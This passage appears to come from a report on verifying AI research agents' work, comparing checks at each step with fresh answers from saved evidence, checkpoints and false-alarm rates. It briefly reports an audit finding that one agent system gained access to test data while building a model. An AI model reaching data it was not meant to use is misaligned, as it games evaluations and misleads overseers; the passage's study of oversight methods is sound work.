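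Some evidence suggests that good records help reviewers find errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a system for scientific data analysis that saves every query, result and version of its code. A second agent searched these records for errors that the researchers had inserted, with an F1 of 96.5%. The proportion of findings that matched inserted errors was also nine times as high for human reviewers who could question such an agent as for those who had only the paper and code. The inserted errors were in data analysis, and an unproved link between two documents may be harder to find.

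### Checking during the work or afterwards

Checking during the work, as Kwon and colleagues' system does, can stop an error before later steps build on it. Rasheed and colleagues add that a check at the end cannot recover reasoning that nobody recorded. They want to block unverified claims as the agent writes. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar system for industrial research. It checks any output with important consequences before the next stage can use it, sends problems back for repair and withholds the output if they remain after a set number of attempts.

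Checking every action can be wasteful, though. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, let an agent read paragraphs and store exact copies of their sentences. When the agent finished, the same model answered the question from those sentences, without seeing the agent's reasoning or proposed answer. The method averaged 4.85 model calls per question. An alternative that checked every action took 35.29 calls and scored 11 to 29 F1 points lower, depending on the model and test set.

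One question asked for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The agent with constant checks soon read that Humphrey's mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun. But it kept exploring other branches of the family and, after 66 model calls, named an unrelated woman. A fresh reading of the sentences it had saved gave the correct answer, Mary.

The two methods also collected evidence differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the timing of the checks. A better comparison comes from a test in which agents searched 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. The fresh answer scored higher than the answer the agent had proposed from the same evidence, by 21 F1 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models are small, and the gain may be smaller for stronger ones.

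A fresh answer doesn't check whether the documents support the chain's claims. In the main tests, 18% to 37% of answers didn't match the reference even though the agent had read every paragraph it needed, though some differed only in wording. With the Anna Berg question, a new reader would see the original text of Document B without the chain's claim that she designed the bridge, but might still make the same assumption about the name.

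Repeated checks can also lower accuracy. When Wan and colleagues let their agent retry after each rejection, accuracy on a general test set rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round, then fell to 59% by the tenth. By then the agent had few fixable wrong answers left, but the verifier kept rejecting some right ones.

Saved checkpoints reduce the work needed to fix an error found late. An audit by Queen and colleagues found that their system had gained access to test data while building a model. They identified the round in which it happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and reran only the affected work. This would not have been enough if the agent had already sent its results to someone or acted on them. It is therefore sensible to check before any action that is hard to undo, and to leave most other checks until the agent has finished.

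### When the answer is enough

Judging only the answer is enough when unsound reasoning rarely leads to a right answer, someone can reliably test the answer, and nobody will use the reasoning itself. A supervisor who wants an obscure date and can check it against a trustworthy register gains little from reading the agent's steps. But a lawyer needs the argument as well as the conclusion, and *LexAgentHallu* found that legal agents reached right answers for wrong reasons.

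Stronger models will make some step checks unnecessary. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 chains of 20 steps contain a bad step. With the judge from the worked example, checking every step would catch 8 of them but also flag about 635 sound chains. Checking only the five riskiest steps would catch 5 or 6 and flag about 224 sound chains. As mistakes become rarer, false alarms take up a larger share of reviewers' time, so a supervisor should check fewer steps or use a more accurate judge.

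Rasheed and colleagues reply that people need to know which source supports each claim even when the claim is right, and need a record to find the cause when it is wrong. That is a good argument for keeping records, but a weaker one for checking every step. They also argue that with larger models, errors shift from planning to writing instead of disappearing. Much of their evidence comes from older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

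Reviewers can't tell whether a new model's mistakes are rare without checking some of its steps. If they check 300 random steps and find them all supported, the true rate of unsupported steps could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a trajectory of 200 steps would contain two unsupported steps on average.
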